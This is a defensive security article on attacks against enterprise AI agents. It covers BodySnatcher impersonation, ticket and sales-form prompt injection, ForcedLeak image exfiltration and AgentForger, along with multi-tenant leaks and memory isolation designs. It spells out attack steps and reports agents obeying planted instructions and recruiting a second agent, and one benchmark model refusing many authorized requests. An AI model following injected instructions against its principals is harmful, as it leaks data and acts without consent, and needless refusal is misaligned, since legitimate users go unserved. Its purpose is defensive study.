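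The agents behind the bridge made the flaw critical. Now Assist AI Agents, the application that added the weak settings, also included an internal topic for running agents. Outside agents had to log in to use this topic through a separate interface ServiceNow had built, but the chat bridge could reach the topic without a login. Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it. Administrators generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only in a channel where someone had deployed it and turned on Now Assist.

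A company could have reviewed its chat bridge before installing the application and correctly found a bot that filed tickets and reset passwords. That review would not have covered agents that could change records. The mistake was to assume that proof of identity suited to a limited chatbot was enough for an agent with an administrator's authority.

### An approval from the attacker

For his demonstration, Costello used an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with the application. The agent had a tool that could create records in any table, and ServiceNow keeps user accounts and their roles in tables. Writing as an administrator, he had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal reset page and logged in.

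The tool ran in supervised mode, so the agent had to ask for confirmation before each change. Its questions went to the preset address, where Costello couldn't see them, but he sent an approval after each request. The agent accepted these approvals because ServiceNow took the answer from the same conversation as the order. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, made a similar mistake when it asked Natalie to confirm a reset she had approved herself.

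Claude Code's permission relay would have rejected this kind of blind approval, because the answer must include an ID shown in the prompt. A stronger control would send the approval request to the real administrator through a separate login, so someone impersonating the administrator in the chat couldn't answer it.

### What ServiceNow fixed in October

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent from customers' systems. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the fix reached most hosted systems on 30 October. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install an update. Details became public on 12 January 2026, the publication date in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, part of the US government's vulnerability database.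 ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

Costello told TechInformed that the flaw put all customers at risk because ServiceNow gave the agent to everyone by default. AppOmni's own report limits the exposure to systems where the new chat settings were active. The report lists Now Assist AI Agents versions from 5.0.24 as affected, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) starts at 5.0.26. The earlier number is the safer one for a company with its own servers. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but it offers no ranking to support this and sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents.

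The repair removed one dangerous combination, but customers can still build chat connections that trust an email address, or agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello recommends requiring a second factor before the bridge links a chat user to an account. Doing so requires changing the setting that names the linking method and having a script attached to the connection carry out the check.

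He also tells customers to switch off agents they don't use. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents idle for more than 90 days. The example agent could do harm in a company where nobody had ever run it, so an inventory limited to agents in daily use would have left it out.

### A support ticket that enlisted a second agent

Costello had earlier found a problem on the same platform that could be exploited without a false identity. He created an account that could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and put instructions for an agent in a ticket's description. Then, as an administrator, he asked an agent to categorise the ticket.

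The first agent could read and summarise tickets but couldn't edit them. AppOmni reports that it followed the planted instructions and enlisted a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same method to give an account the administrator role and to email data out of the system.

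Three defaults let the agents find each other. The language models that ServiceNow offered for conversations supported agent discovery, which lets a coordinating program search for an agent suited to a task. ServiceNow grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team, often without users realising it. It also marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it.

The agents used the administrator's permissions to follow instructions written by a user with very few permissions. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent normally runs with the identity of whoever starts it, which is sensible for direct requests. If Ash had worked this way, Aditya's requests for other people's email would have run with Aditya's permissions and found nothing. The rule fails when the agent reads text written by someone other than the person who started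 it, which makes the agent a confused deputy for the text's author.

Passing the task to a second agent doesn't fix this. ServiceNow uses the identity the previous agent ran under to decide whether the next one may start. The second agent's request was therefore treated as an administrator's, and none of the checks considered the ticket's author. ServiceNow also warns that the access lists for starting an agent don't limit what it can do afterwards.

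An operator can instead run an agent under a dedicated account with a few fixed roles. A newer control, role masking, limits an agent to some of the roles held by the person who starts it. In a post on ServiceNow's site, Chen describes it as a required setting from version 6.0 of the agents application. But ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026, warns that agents inherit all of a user's roles unless an administrator has set a system property to "true". An operator should therefore check the property rather than assume from the version number that masking is on. Masking could stop a ticket-editing agent from creating administrators, but the agent would still need a role that lets it edit tickets.

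### Is agent discovery a vulnerability?

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* explains that the design lets agents that each do one job well work together on larger tasks, so a company doesn't have to build one agent that does everything. ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, crediting Costello, but discovery was still on by default when AdExchanger wrote about it in early 2026.

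Costello agreed that the behaviour was expected, but told The Hacker News (2025) that this made the finding alarming, because companies can easily overlook the settings involved. He replied to ServiceNow that agent discovery should be off until a customer chooses it. He also told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, and accepted that this would remove some of the benefit of automation.

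AppOmni's report recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. It also recommends grouping agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't enlist one with broad powers. Companies should also leave off the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. ServiceNow disables it by default.

Supervised mode is more useful here than it was against BodySnatcher, where the impostor answered the agent's questions. In this case the question goes to the administrator who asked for the ticket to be categorised. A request to edit a different ticket would look out of place if the administrator read it.

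Costello has the better argument about the default for agent discovery, though ServiceNow can fairly argue that customers control the settings. OpenClaw's developers take a similar view of injections that use only permitted tools, but OpenClaw's defaults are for one trusted operator. A help desk takes requests from people with few permissions, so an agent that reads tickets will routinely read text from people who shouldn't be able to direct it. Customers who want their agents to cooperate could still turn discovery on after deciding which agents should work together.

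### A sales form and an expired domain

Salesforce sells customer relationship software, in which companies keep records of their customers and potential buyers, called leads. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form that anyone can fill in on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead. Salesforce later added Agentforce, a platform for agents that can read those records.

In ForcedLeak, a weakness found by the security firm Noma, an attacker submitted the form with instructions in one of its fields. Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent about that lead. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the agent then followed the instructions, collecting the email addresses of other leads and adding them to the web address of an image in its answer. Loading the image would send the email addresses to whoever ran the site. Link previews in chat apps leak data in much the same way.

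Salesforce defended against this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load material. One domain on the list had expired, so an outsider could register it. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, quotes Noma's view that the attack combined this bypass with weak validation of context and an overly permissive model.

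Salesforce's list hadn't changed since the company approved it, but it included a domain without showing who owned it. Domain registrations lapse unless renewed, so a stranger can take over a domain without any change to the list. A re-audit has to check who controls each approved destination, as well as whether the address is on the list.

Noma reported the weakness on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September, 42 days after Noma's report, and that the details became public on 25 September. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output.

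These fixes close the exfiltration route, but they don't stop an agent from following instructions in a lead. A planted instruction could still make an agent give an employee a false summary, for example, because that requires no outside address. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, Salesforce claims only that the patches keep output from reaching untrusted addresses, and calls prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

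### Delayed input

ForcedLeak is an example of delayed input, in which outside text enters a system at one time and reaches an agent later. Suppose a company's sales form has been public since January:

1. In March, a stranger submits the form with instructions for an agent. The company has no agent, so the text sits in the database.
2. In June, the company gives its sales staff an agent that can read leads.
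3. In September, an employee asks the agent about the March lead, and the agent reads the instructions.

A reviewer who asks in June who can message the agent will hear that only sales staff can. The September message would also pass a sender check, since it comes from a real employee with a valid login. The external input channel is the form, whose part in the attack ended six months before that message, so taking it off the website in June wouldn't have helped.

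The reviewer therefore has to ask who wrote the data the agent can read, including data from before the agent existed. The Sentry attack also used a public channel older than the agent, but in that case the developer was asking about a new error report. A company's stored records may include years of submissions, and the agent can read all of them on its first day.

Delay also makes testing and repair harder. A tester who submits a hostile form and watches for an hour will see nothing unless someone asks the agent about that lead. After a fix, old instructions remain in the database and may work again if a later change gives the agent another way to send data out. Hackread reports advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions. This does cover the records where old instructions would be stored, but a search for suspicious wording will probably miss some polite requests, like the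 ones that succeeded against Ash.

Once text is stored, there is also often no record of who wrote it. The employee sees a lead with a name, a company and a description, and the agent receives the same fields. Unless the database records that a stranger filled in the description, no later program can treat it differently from a colleague's note. Recording the author of each field would let ordinary code take away the agent's email and editing tools whenever the agent opened a stranger's text. But a salesperson then couldn't have the agent read a new lead and email a reply in the same session.

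Costello's hostile ticket is also delayed input, because its instructions had no effect until an administrator asked about the ticket. ServiceNow can at least look up which account filed a ticket, but it didn't use that information to limit the agents that read the ticket.

### A link that created an agent

OpenAI's workspace agents run inside an organisation's managed ChatGPT workspace. Employees create them in Agent Builder and connect them to company apps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that the organisation's existing controls on identity, roles, apps and connections also govern the agents' access.

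On 23 July 2026 the security firm Zenity disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in Agent Builder. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes an employee who opens what looks like a normal ChatGPT link. Agent Builder then creates an agent, authorises it and runs it inside the company, all without asking for confirmation. The agent has the employee's access, follows the attacker's instructions, and has its approvals switched off.

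The attack entered through a parameter, which is text in a web address that tells the site what to do when the page opens. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the parameter over-permissive and classes the attack as cross-site request forgery. In this long-known type of attack, a logged-in victim opens the attacker's link, and the site treats the resulting request as the victim's own. Websites commonly prevent this by asking the user to confirm or by requiring a secret value that only their own pages can supply.

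The forged request left behind an agent that kept working, whereas one sent to an ordinary website might change a setting or make one payment. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent checked the attacker's inbox for new orders every five minutes. The attacker needed the link only once and could send orders by email from then on. The agent also reused the permissions the employee had already given to apps, so it didn't have to ask for them again.

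The failure came from assuming that an employee whose account creates an agent has chosen to create it. When the employee has not, every control that relies on their identity fails, because the account and its permissions are genuine. An ordinary sender check on the new agent would not have helped either, because the attacker, who had configured the agent and was in effect its operator, could decide whose messages it would accept.

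TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the parameter before Zenity's announcement and that nobody had detected any abuse. Removing the parameter stops new links from working, but wouldn't by itself delete an agent that a link had already created. A company that used workspace agents before the fix should list its agents and ask each agent's supposed owner whether they made it, starting with agents that run on a schedule, read mail from outside or skip approvals.

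### What each check failed to establish

In all four attacks, the software correctly checked an identity or permission, then relied on that result for something the check didn't prove.

| Weakness | What the software accepted | What it hadn't established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BodySnatcher | A shared secret and a known email address | Whether the employee was writing |
| Hostile support ticket | The administrator's permissions | Whether the ticket's author could give such orders |
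| ForcedLeak | The employee's login and a domain on the approved list | Who wrote the lead, and who owned the domain |
| AgentForger | The employee's login and app permissions | Whether the employee wanted an agent |

BodySnatcher depended on weak proof of identity, so a second factor would have prevented the impersonation even if the secret had leaked and the powerful agent had remained. It would not have stopped the attacks through the ticket and the sales lead, because the administrator and the salesperson were who they claimed to be. Those attacks depended on stored content with no label that limited its authority.

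AgentForger needs a different kind of review, because strong logins and labels on every stored record would not have stopped an employee from clicking the link. Someone had to notice that a web address could supply instructions to Agent Builder, and an inventory of chat accounts, forms and webhooks wouldn't normally include web addresses. Customers had little chance of finding this themselves, but they could have asked to be notified of every new agent and required a second person to approve it before it ran. Costello recommends such an approval step for ServiceNow agents, and ServiceNow's management tool can enforce one.

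### Demonstrations and known attacks

All four findings come from researchers who demonstrated an attack and reported it, and none documents a theft from a customer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the hostile-ticket finding as risk research rather than an incident. Reports on ForcedLeak are also conditional, with Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* stating that attackers "could have" stolen data. In Cline's case, by contrast, someone did publish an unauthorised release.

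A severity score of 9.3 or 9.4 measures how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow, not how often anyone has used it. All four findings come from firms that sell protection for business software or AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the worst outcome. The vendors' responses support the basic facts. ServiceNow, Salesforce and OpenAI all changed their products, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour it declined to change.

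In its advisory on BodySnatcher, quoted by Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow says it is "not aware of any instances of this issue being exploited". How reassuring this is depends on which records ServiceNow examined. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user. An investigator who read only those logs would see an administrator ask for a new account and approve it. Costello suggests checking the transaction logs for an internet address the administrator doesn't normally use, and checking new accounts for an outside email address.

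## One agent serving several users or customers

Most of the controls described so far separate people who are allowed to direct an agent from people who aren't. With multi-tenant access, every user might be legitimate. Suppose the release assistant's two clients are a bank and an airline, and each asks only about its own builds. The company still has to protect each client from the other.

An operator who lets one more sender message a private agent mainly has to decide what that sender may do, but a company that adds a second customer also has to decide what the agent may tell the first. Data can leak from any customer to any other, so n customers create n(n − 1) possible leak paths, which is 2 for two customers and 90 for ten.

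### Asana's server for AI tools

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot look up a customer's projects and tasks. Asana's *MCP Server* page described the server as an experimental beta, provided "as is". On 4 June Asana found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another.

In a notice to customers quoted by the security firm UpGuard (2025), Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its own code and said it was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity". The exposed information could include projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security newsletter, describes the cause as a logic flaw, but Lyons wrote in The Register that Asana's public incident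 report gave no details of the coding error.

Asana said it took the server offline as soon as it found the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status page, shows that the first post, on 5 June, mentioned only maintenance. Asana first mentioned a bug there on 16 June, the day it notified customers, and reported the server working again on 17 June. It didn't tell The Register how many customers were affected, but it told BleepingComputer the number was roughly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

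Asana reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect by hand. It offered them logs and asked them to delete any data that belonged to another organisation. Deletion may be difficult when an assistant has fetched the data, because the assistant could already have copied it into a summary, a report or its own memory.

An employee could ask an assistant an ordinary question and receive another company's tasks in the answer, with no attacker involved. A sender check would have admitted the request because it came from a paying customer. The assistant might have had only one operator, so a company that reviews only its own agent can miss that the agent calls a system shared with other customers, such as a supplier's server.

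### What customers can share by accident

The release assistant has at least seven parts that the bank and the airline might share without anyone having decided that they should.

| Shared part | How the bank's use could affect the airline, or the reverse |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation context | The bank's question is still in the model's context when the airline writes |
| Long-term memory | The assistant recalls the bank's unannounced security flaw while answering the airline |
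| Search index | The airline searches for "login failures" and finds the bank's incident report |
| Tool credentials | One repository token opens both clients' code |
| Cache | The assistant reuses its answer to the bank's "What is in my release?" when the airline asks the same question |
| Logs | The airline downloads its activity log and finds the bank's requests in it |
| Spending limit | The bank uses up the month's allowance and the airline's requests fail |

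The cache fails in this example because the program looks up stored answers by the wording of the question alone. Adding the client's ID to the lookup would fix it. The software that runs the model often has a less visible cache. To save computation, it keeps intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, cites research showing that this reuse can leak prompts between customers. Someone who guesses the start of another customer's prompt can look for signs, such as a faster reply, that the software has processed it before. The review also describes how a customer could search a shared index with a query designed to match another customer's private documents.

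The company can separate some of these parts and still expose customers through the rest. If it clears the conversation before switching clients but keeps one memory for all of them, the assistant can bring the bank's secret into the airline's conversation.

### Models as gatekeepers

The simplest design gives the model everyone's data and tells it who may see what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested how well 26 models do this in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). In one scenario, a model guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. An HR director on the list asks for total salaries, while an engineer who isn't on it asks about pay cuts. Another model plays the users, and the conversation lasts up to ten rounds. In some versions, the unauthorised users falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or use role-play.

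The privacy score measures how well the model avoids telling people things they aren't allowed to know. The utility score measures how well it serves the people who are entitled to an answer. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

A model can score high on privacy by refusing too much. By the last round, the older GPT-5.2 disclosed nothing to unauthorised users but failed to serve about 55% of authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 4% of authorised requests but leaked something in 36% of conversations. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, but its privacy score of 98.1 is still weak protection for a customer whose competitor can ask repeatedly.

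Protection also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a company that tested it only with single questions would have seen almost no leaks.

Yang and colleagues then reran the conversations for four models with only one user in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but GPT-5.2 leaked much more. Its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, while its utility rose from 60.3 to 99.5. Yang and colleagues suggest that in the multi-user conversations, legitimate users kept the model focused on the access rules, while attackers made it refuse too often. Single-user results in a re-audit therefore don't predict how a model will treat several users, and they can overstate or understate how much it leaks.

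The scenarios are synthetic, although human raters judged a sample of 60 to be mostly plausible. The scenarios also put the secret in the model's context from the start, so the scores measure how well the model keeps it. A company doesn't have to rely on the model for this if its software keeps the bank's data out of the context while the airline is asking.

### Where to check who owns a memory

An agent with long-term memory typically saves notes and later searches them for the ones most similar to the current question. In pooled retrieval, everyone's notes are in one collection, and the search doesn't filter them by owner. If the airline asks why Friday's release is late, the closest match may be the bank's note that a login flaw has delayed Friday's release.

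MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues (2026), traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report that MemLeak used synthetic users and compared three places to check ownership:

- Before the search, by giving each user a separate store.
- During the search, by considering only notes labelled with that user's ID.
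- After the search, by checking the owner of each result before the model receives it.

Each check could block the leak on its own in those experiments, but they can fail in different ways. With separate stores, a developer who forgets the ownership condition in a new search function still can't expose the bank's notes, as long as the function opens only the airline's store. A check after the search also catches that mistake, but it may leave too few results. If the search returns five notes and four belong to the bank, the airline's answer rests on one note, even if the airline has four more that would have helped. A filter during the search avoids this problem, but every search has to include it.

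The filter has to exclude other users' notes completely. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, explains why a lower ranking isn't enough. Suppose the search multiplies the similarity of a forbidden note by 0.5. The bank's note has a similarity of 0.96 and scores 0.48, while the airline's best note has a similarity of 0.40 and keeps that score. The forbidden note comes first. *MAP-Graph* therefore begins with the set of notes that agent a may read,

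C(a) = {m : CanRead(a, m) = 1},

and ranks only those.

Lin and colleagues state the same requirement for any user π and query q as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

where M is the memory, R returns the search results and scope(m) is the set of users who may read note m. They add that summaries need a check of their own, because a summary can combine notes with different permissions. *MAP-Graph* gives each new summary the intersection of its sources' permissions. If the bank and the staff may read one note, and the airline and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a summary of both.

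Accurate ownership records don't prevent leaks if the search fails to use them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service with 192 probes, of which 164 asked for data belonging to another group within the same tenant. The search returned that data in 43.9% of the 164 probes (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 51.6%). It also missed data that the requester was entitled to in 14.3% of the other 28. In a separate test, the service correctly recorded who had written every note. The next day, its developers closed a related gap in reading notes directly by ID. The 43.9% figure doesn't measure leaks between customers with separate tenants, but a company that made each client a group in a single tenant would have exposed its clients to the same weakness.

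### Five levels of isolation

An operator can separate users in several ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Isolation | What keeps users apart | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model | The model follows a rule such as "never discuss one client with another" | A user persuades the model, or it makes a mistake in a long conversation |
| Session labels | The gateway puts each message in the right conversation | The conversations share tools and memory |
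| Ownership filters in code | Every read and write checks the user's ID | A developer omits one check, or a record has the wrong owner |
| Separate memory and credentials for each user | The store and the outside services refuse requests for other users' data | The program loads the wrong user's credentials, or users still share a cache |
| A separate deployment for each tenant | Each tenant has its own gateway, machine and accounts | Deployments use the same faulty supplier, or an administrator's account controls them all |

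Better instructions can help, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues gave four models an authenticated list of each user's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. They tested the models on tasks where users gave incompatible orders, not on the salary database. Qwen3-30B carried out the correct orders 7.3 percentage points more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5.8 points less often. The changes for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

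*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that how a note in an agent's memory ties a credential to its owner also affects whether the agent misuses the credential for someone else. "The bank's deployment token" is therefore a better note than "deployment token", but the program should not load the bank's token when the agent is working for the airline.

Session labels keep the transcripts apart but don't authorise anything, as OpenClaw's documentation states about its own session keys. Ownership filters do authorise access, as long as developers apply them at every entrance. In *memorywire* (2026), a format for storing and managing agents' memories, the management page changes a note only if both the note's ID and the agent's match the database, so someone working on agent A can't delete agent B's notes by guessing their IDs. However, everyone who uses the page logs in with the same access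 token, so the software can't distinguish one operator from another. *memorywire* acknowledges that this check does not isolate tenants and plans separate permissions for each operator.

With separate credentials, a service that never sees the conversation decides whether to allow access. If the assistant uses the airline's repository token while it works for the airline, the repository will reject a request for the bank's code, even if the airline persuaded the model to make it. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler, and it would have stopped the plain requests for other people's email in *Agents of Chaos*. The program outside the model must choose the credential based on the login, because if the model can choose, the airline can try to persuade it to use the bank's token.

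Separate deployments also protect against errors in the agent's own software, which is one reason to follow OpenClaw's rule of one cell per tenant. But the deployments may still call the same systems. If the bank and the airline had each run their own assistant in May 2025 and connected it to Asana's server, the bug could still have exposed one company's data to the other.

### Separating a guest from an owner

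SEAgent, a research design that controls agents from outside the model, can enforce separation between users who share tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a smart home agent that can pass on messages and open the front door. The owner and a guest can both talk to the agent, but the guest may only leave a message, not open the door.

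Ji and colleagues attacked an agent protected by SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to resist injections. They combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with a guest's order to ignore earlier instructions and open the door. The attack still had a "practically high feasibility", and they conclude that the system needs to isolate the users' contexts.

In their formal model, each agent a has one context c_a, which accumulates everything the agent does and writes. To isolate users, the operator would replace c_a with a separate context c_{a,u} for each user u. The guest's order would then go into c_{a,guest}, not into the context the agent uses when working for the owner.

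That still leaves the messages, because the owner wants the agent to read them. SEAgent handles this second route by tracking where information goes. The operator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and writes policies about which paths between them are allowed. In the smart home, a policy could work like this:

1. The operator labels the guest message tool as a source of untrusted text and the door tool as sensitive.
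2. The owner asks the agent to read the latest messages.
3. SEAgent records that text has passed from the message tool to the agent.
4. The text contains an order to open the door, and the model calls the door tool.
5. SEAgent finds a path from the untrusted source to the sensitive tool, and blocks the call or asks the owner.

The policy applies however the guest words the message. It will also interrupt an owner who says, "Read Ben's message and let him in if he has arrived", because that request creates the same path. In that case, asking the owner is better than blocking the call, provided the question goes to the owner and not into the conversation with the guest.

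Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, which covered injections through tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool a separate model, completed up to 34% fewer.

### What non-interference would require

Those results concern attacks that make an agent misuse its tools. Customers of a shared agent need a broader property, which computer scientists call non-interference: nothing that one user does may change what another user sees. If x_A and x_B are everything that users A and B send, and O_B is everything that B sees, then

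O_B(x_A, x_B) = O_B(x′_A, x_B)

for every possible x_A, x′_A and x_B. The airline should get the same answers whether the bank has reported a secret flaw, asked about the weather or sent nothing.

A claim that SEAgent provides non-interference depends on Ji and colleagues' assumptions about the system. They assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes a bug like Asana's. They also assume that an agent exceeds its privileges only when hostile input prompts it to, which excludes the release assistant telling the airline about the bank's flaw while trying to be helpful. When customers share an agent, these two excluded cases may be the most likely ways for data to leak.

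Their definition of an attack is also narrower than non-interference. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ outside T_q, the smallest set of actions needed to answer query q. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, but not the reply to the user, which is a separate part of their model. If the bank's secret is already in the context, the assistant can include it in its reply to the airline without making an extra tool call. This wouldn't count as privilege escalation under their definition, even though it is the leak the bank would worry about.

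The operator also has to label every tool and database correctly and send all traffic through the monitor. Even then, a shared spending limit or a busy build machine can break non-interference. For example, the airline may wait longer whenever the bank is running a large build. A company can reduce this interference by giving each client a separate quota. For most business agents, a small difference in waiting time matters much less than a disclosed document, so perfect non-interference is rarely worth pursuing. The company should state which effects it accepts and make sure that none of them discloses customer data.

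### The cost of keeping customers apart

Separate deployments take a lot of work to maintain. A company with 40 clients would have to monitor 40 gateways, replace 40 sets of credentials after a leak, and install each security fix 40 times. Any gateway that missed a fix would remain vulnerable. Separate stores and credentials within one deployment take less work, but a flaw in the shared gateway could then affect all 40 clients.

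Isolation also removes some of what makes a shared agent useful. The assistant could diagnose a crash faster if it knew that another client had reported the same one. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a compromise for memory. The software records who took part in the conversation where the agent learned something, and lets the agent recall it only when everyone now present took part in that conversation. Adding someone to a conversation therefore never lets the agent recall more. If the bank and the airline discuss a joint project with the assistant, it can use what it learned in a later meeting between them. If a supplier joins that meeting, the assistant can no longer recall those notes.

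The rule can withhold information that both clients already have. If both have separately told the assistant about the same outage, it still can't mention the outage when they meet, because neither was present when the other reported it. *Authorization Before Context* leaves this case to future work. The company could handle it by having an employee write a notice about the outage, remove anything that identifies a client and publish it in a store that every client's agent can read but not change. This takes staff time and delays the information, but it lets a person decide what is shared between clients.

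Some shared work may improve when fewer people direct the agent. Yang and colleagues also had models schedule meetings for several people. When one organiser spoke for everyone and answered the model using the participants' calendars, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models tested. For a joint project, an operator could let one named person give the instructions and answer the agent's questions, using only data the other participants have agreed to share.

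The right level of separation depends mainly on what the users could already see without the agent. Colleagues who have access to the same files lose little privacy by sharing a memory, and ownership filters are a reasonable choice for a team with a few private documents. Customers who have no access to each other's data need at least separate memory and credentials, with code selecting which ones the agent uses. If the agent can also run commands, as the release assistant can, one client's command could read another's files on the same machine, so each client should have a separate deployment.

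## How much each kind of guardrail stops

Keeping customers apart doesn't protect an agent from hostile text in a bug report that anyone can file. A company that accepts such text needs other guardrails, and some idea of how often each one fails. Two rules of thumb can help it identify the agents most at risk. They are based on what an agent can read and do, and don't rely on the model to resist attacks.

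### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker whose text it reads can tell it to find private data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid giving one agent all three.

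Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on his idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

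Meta's second and third properties are broader than Willison's, so Meta's list covers unwanted actions as well as data theft. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports and can restart a company's servers, but can't send anything outside the company. A stranger files a report telling it to shut the servers down. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, but it doesn't have the lethal trifecta because it can't send out stolen data.

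Before the company connects its public bug tracker, the release assistant has properties B and C. It can read private code and incident notes (B), and it can run commands and post messages (C). Meta describes a similar agent, an internal coder that changes production systems with little human supervision. The coder avoids property A because a filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the model receives it. People review anything the filter wrongly rejects. Connecting the bug tracker adds property A to the release assistant, which then has all three properties, although its tools and permissions haven't changed.

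The company can then remove any one of the properties:

- To remove A, it gives the assistant only text that staff have written. The assistant can no longer diagnose customers' reports directly.
- To remove B, it has a separate agent read the reports, with public code and no internal credentials.
- To remove C, it lets the assistant draft replies and commands, which a person checks before anything happens.

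Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then give up external communication before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way because any hostile text from the web stays in the model's context. If the agent regained the ability to send messages, it could follow instructions in that text to send out the internal data it had since read.

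### What the two rules miss

Meta's original diagram marked any two properties as safe. Willison (2025) objects in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with properties A and C can do harm without access to private data. For example, if an agent updates a company's public status page, a stranger could get it to announce a false outage. Meta's researchers accepted the objection and relabelled the diagram. The rule is better understood as a minimum requirement.

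mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters for agents with long-term memory. An agent could read a stranger's text in one session and save part of it as a note, then read the note in a later session with private data and the ability to send email. Each session might appear to satisfy the rule, but together they complete the attack. The editable "constitution" that Ash linked to in its memory worked in much the same way. A company should therefore treat notes derived from outside text as untrusted input when the agent reads them again.

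Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious effects of injection, such as false information in a reply. A design that satisfies the rule can also fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta concedes that some useful agents don't fit the rule well, including background processes that nobody is available to supervise.

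### Why a 1% failure rate stops being acceptable

Suppose each hostile message has probability p of making an agent do what the attacker wants, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, then 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Hostile attempts | Chance of at least one success |
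| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

While only trusted staff could write to the release assistant, it faced almost no attacks, though staff might paste in a hostile document. A model that failed against 1% of attacks was therefore acceptable. A public form can raise the number of attacks to thousands without changing that failure rate. A security team that retests the model after the form opens may get the same result and wrongly conclude that the risk hasn't changed.

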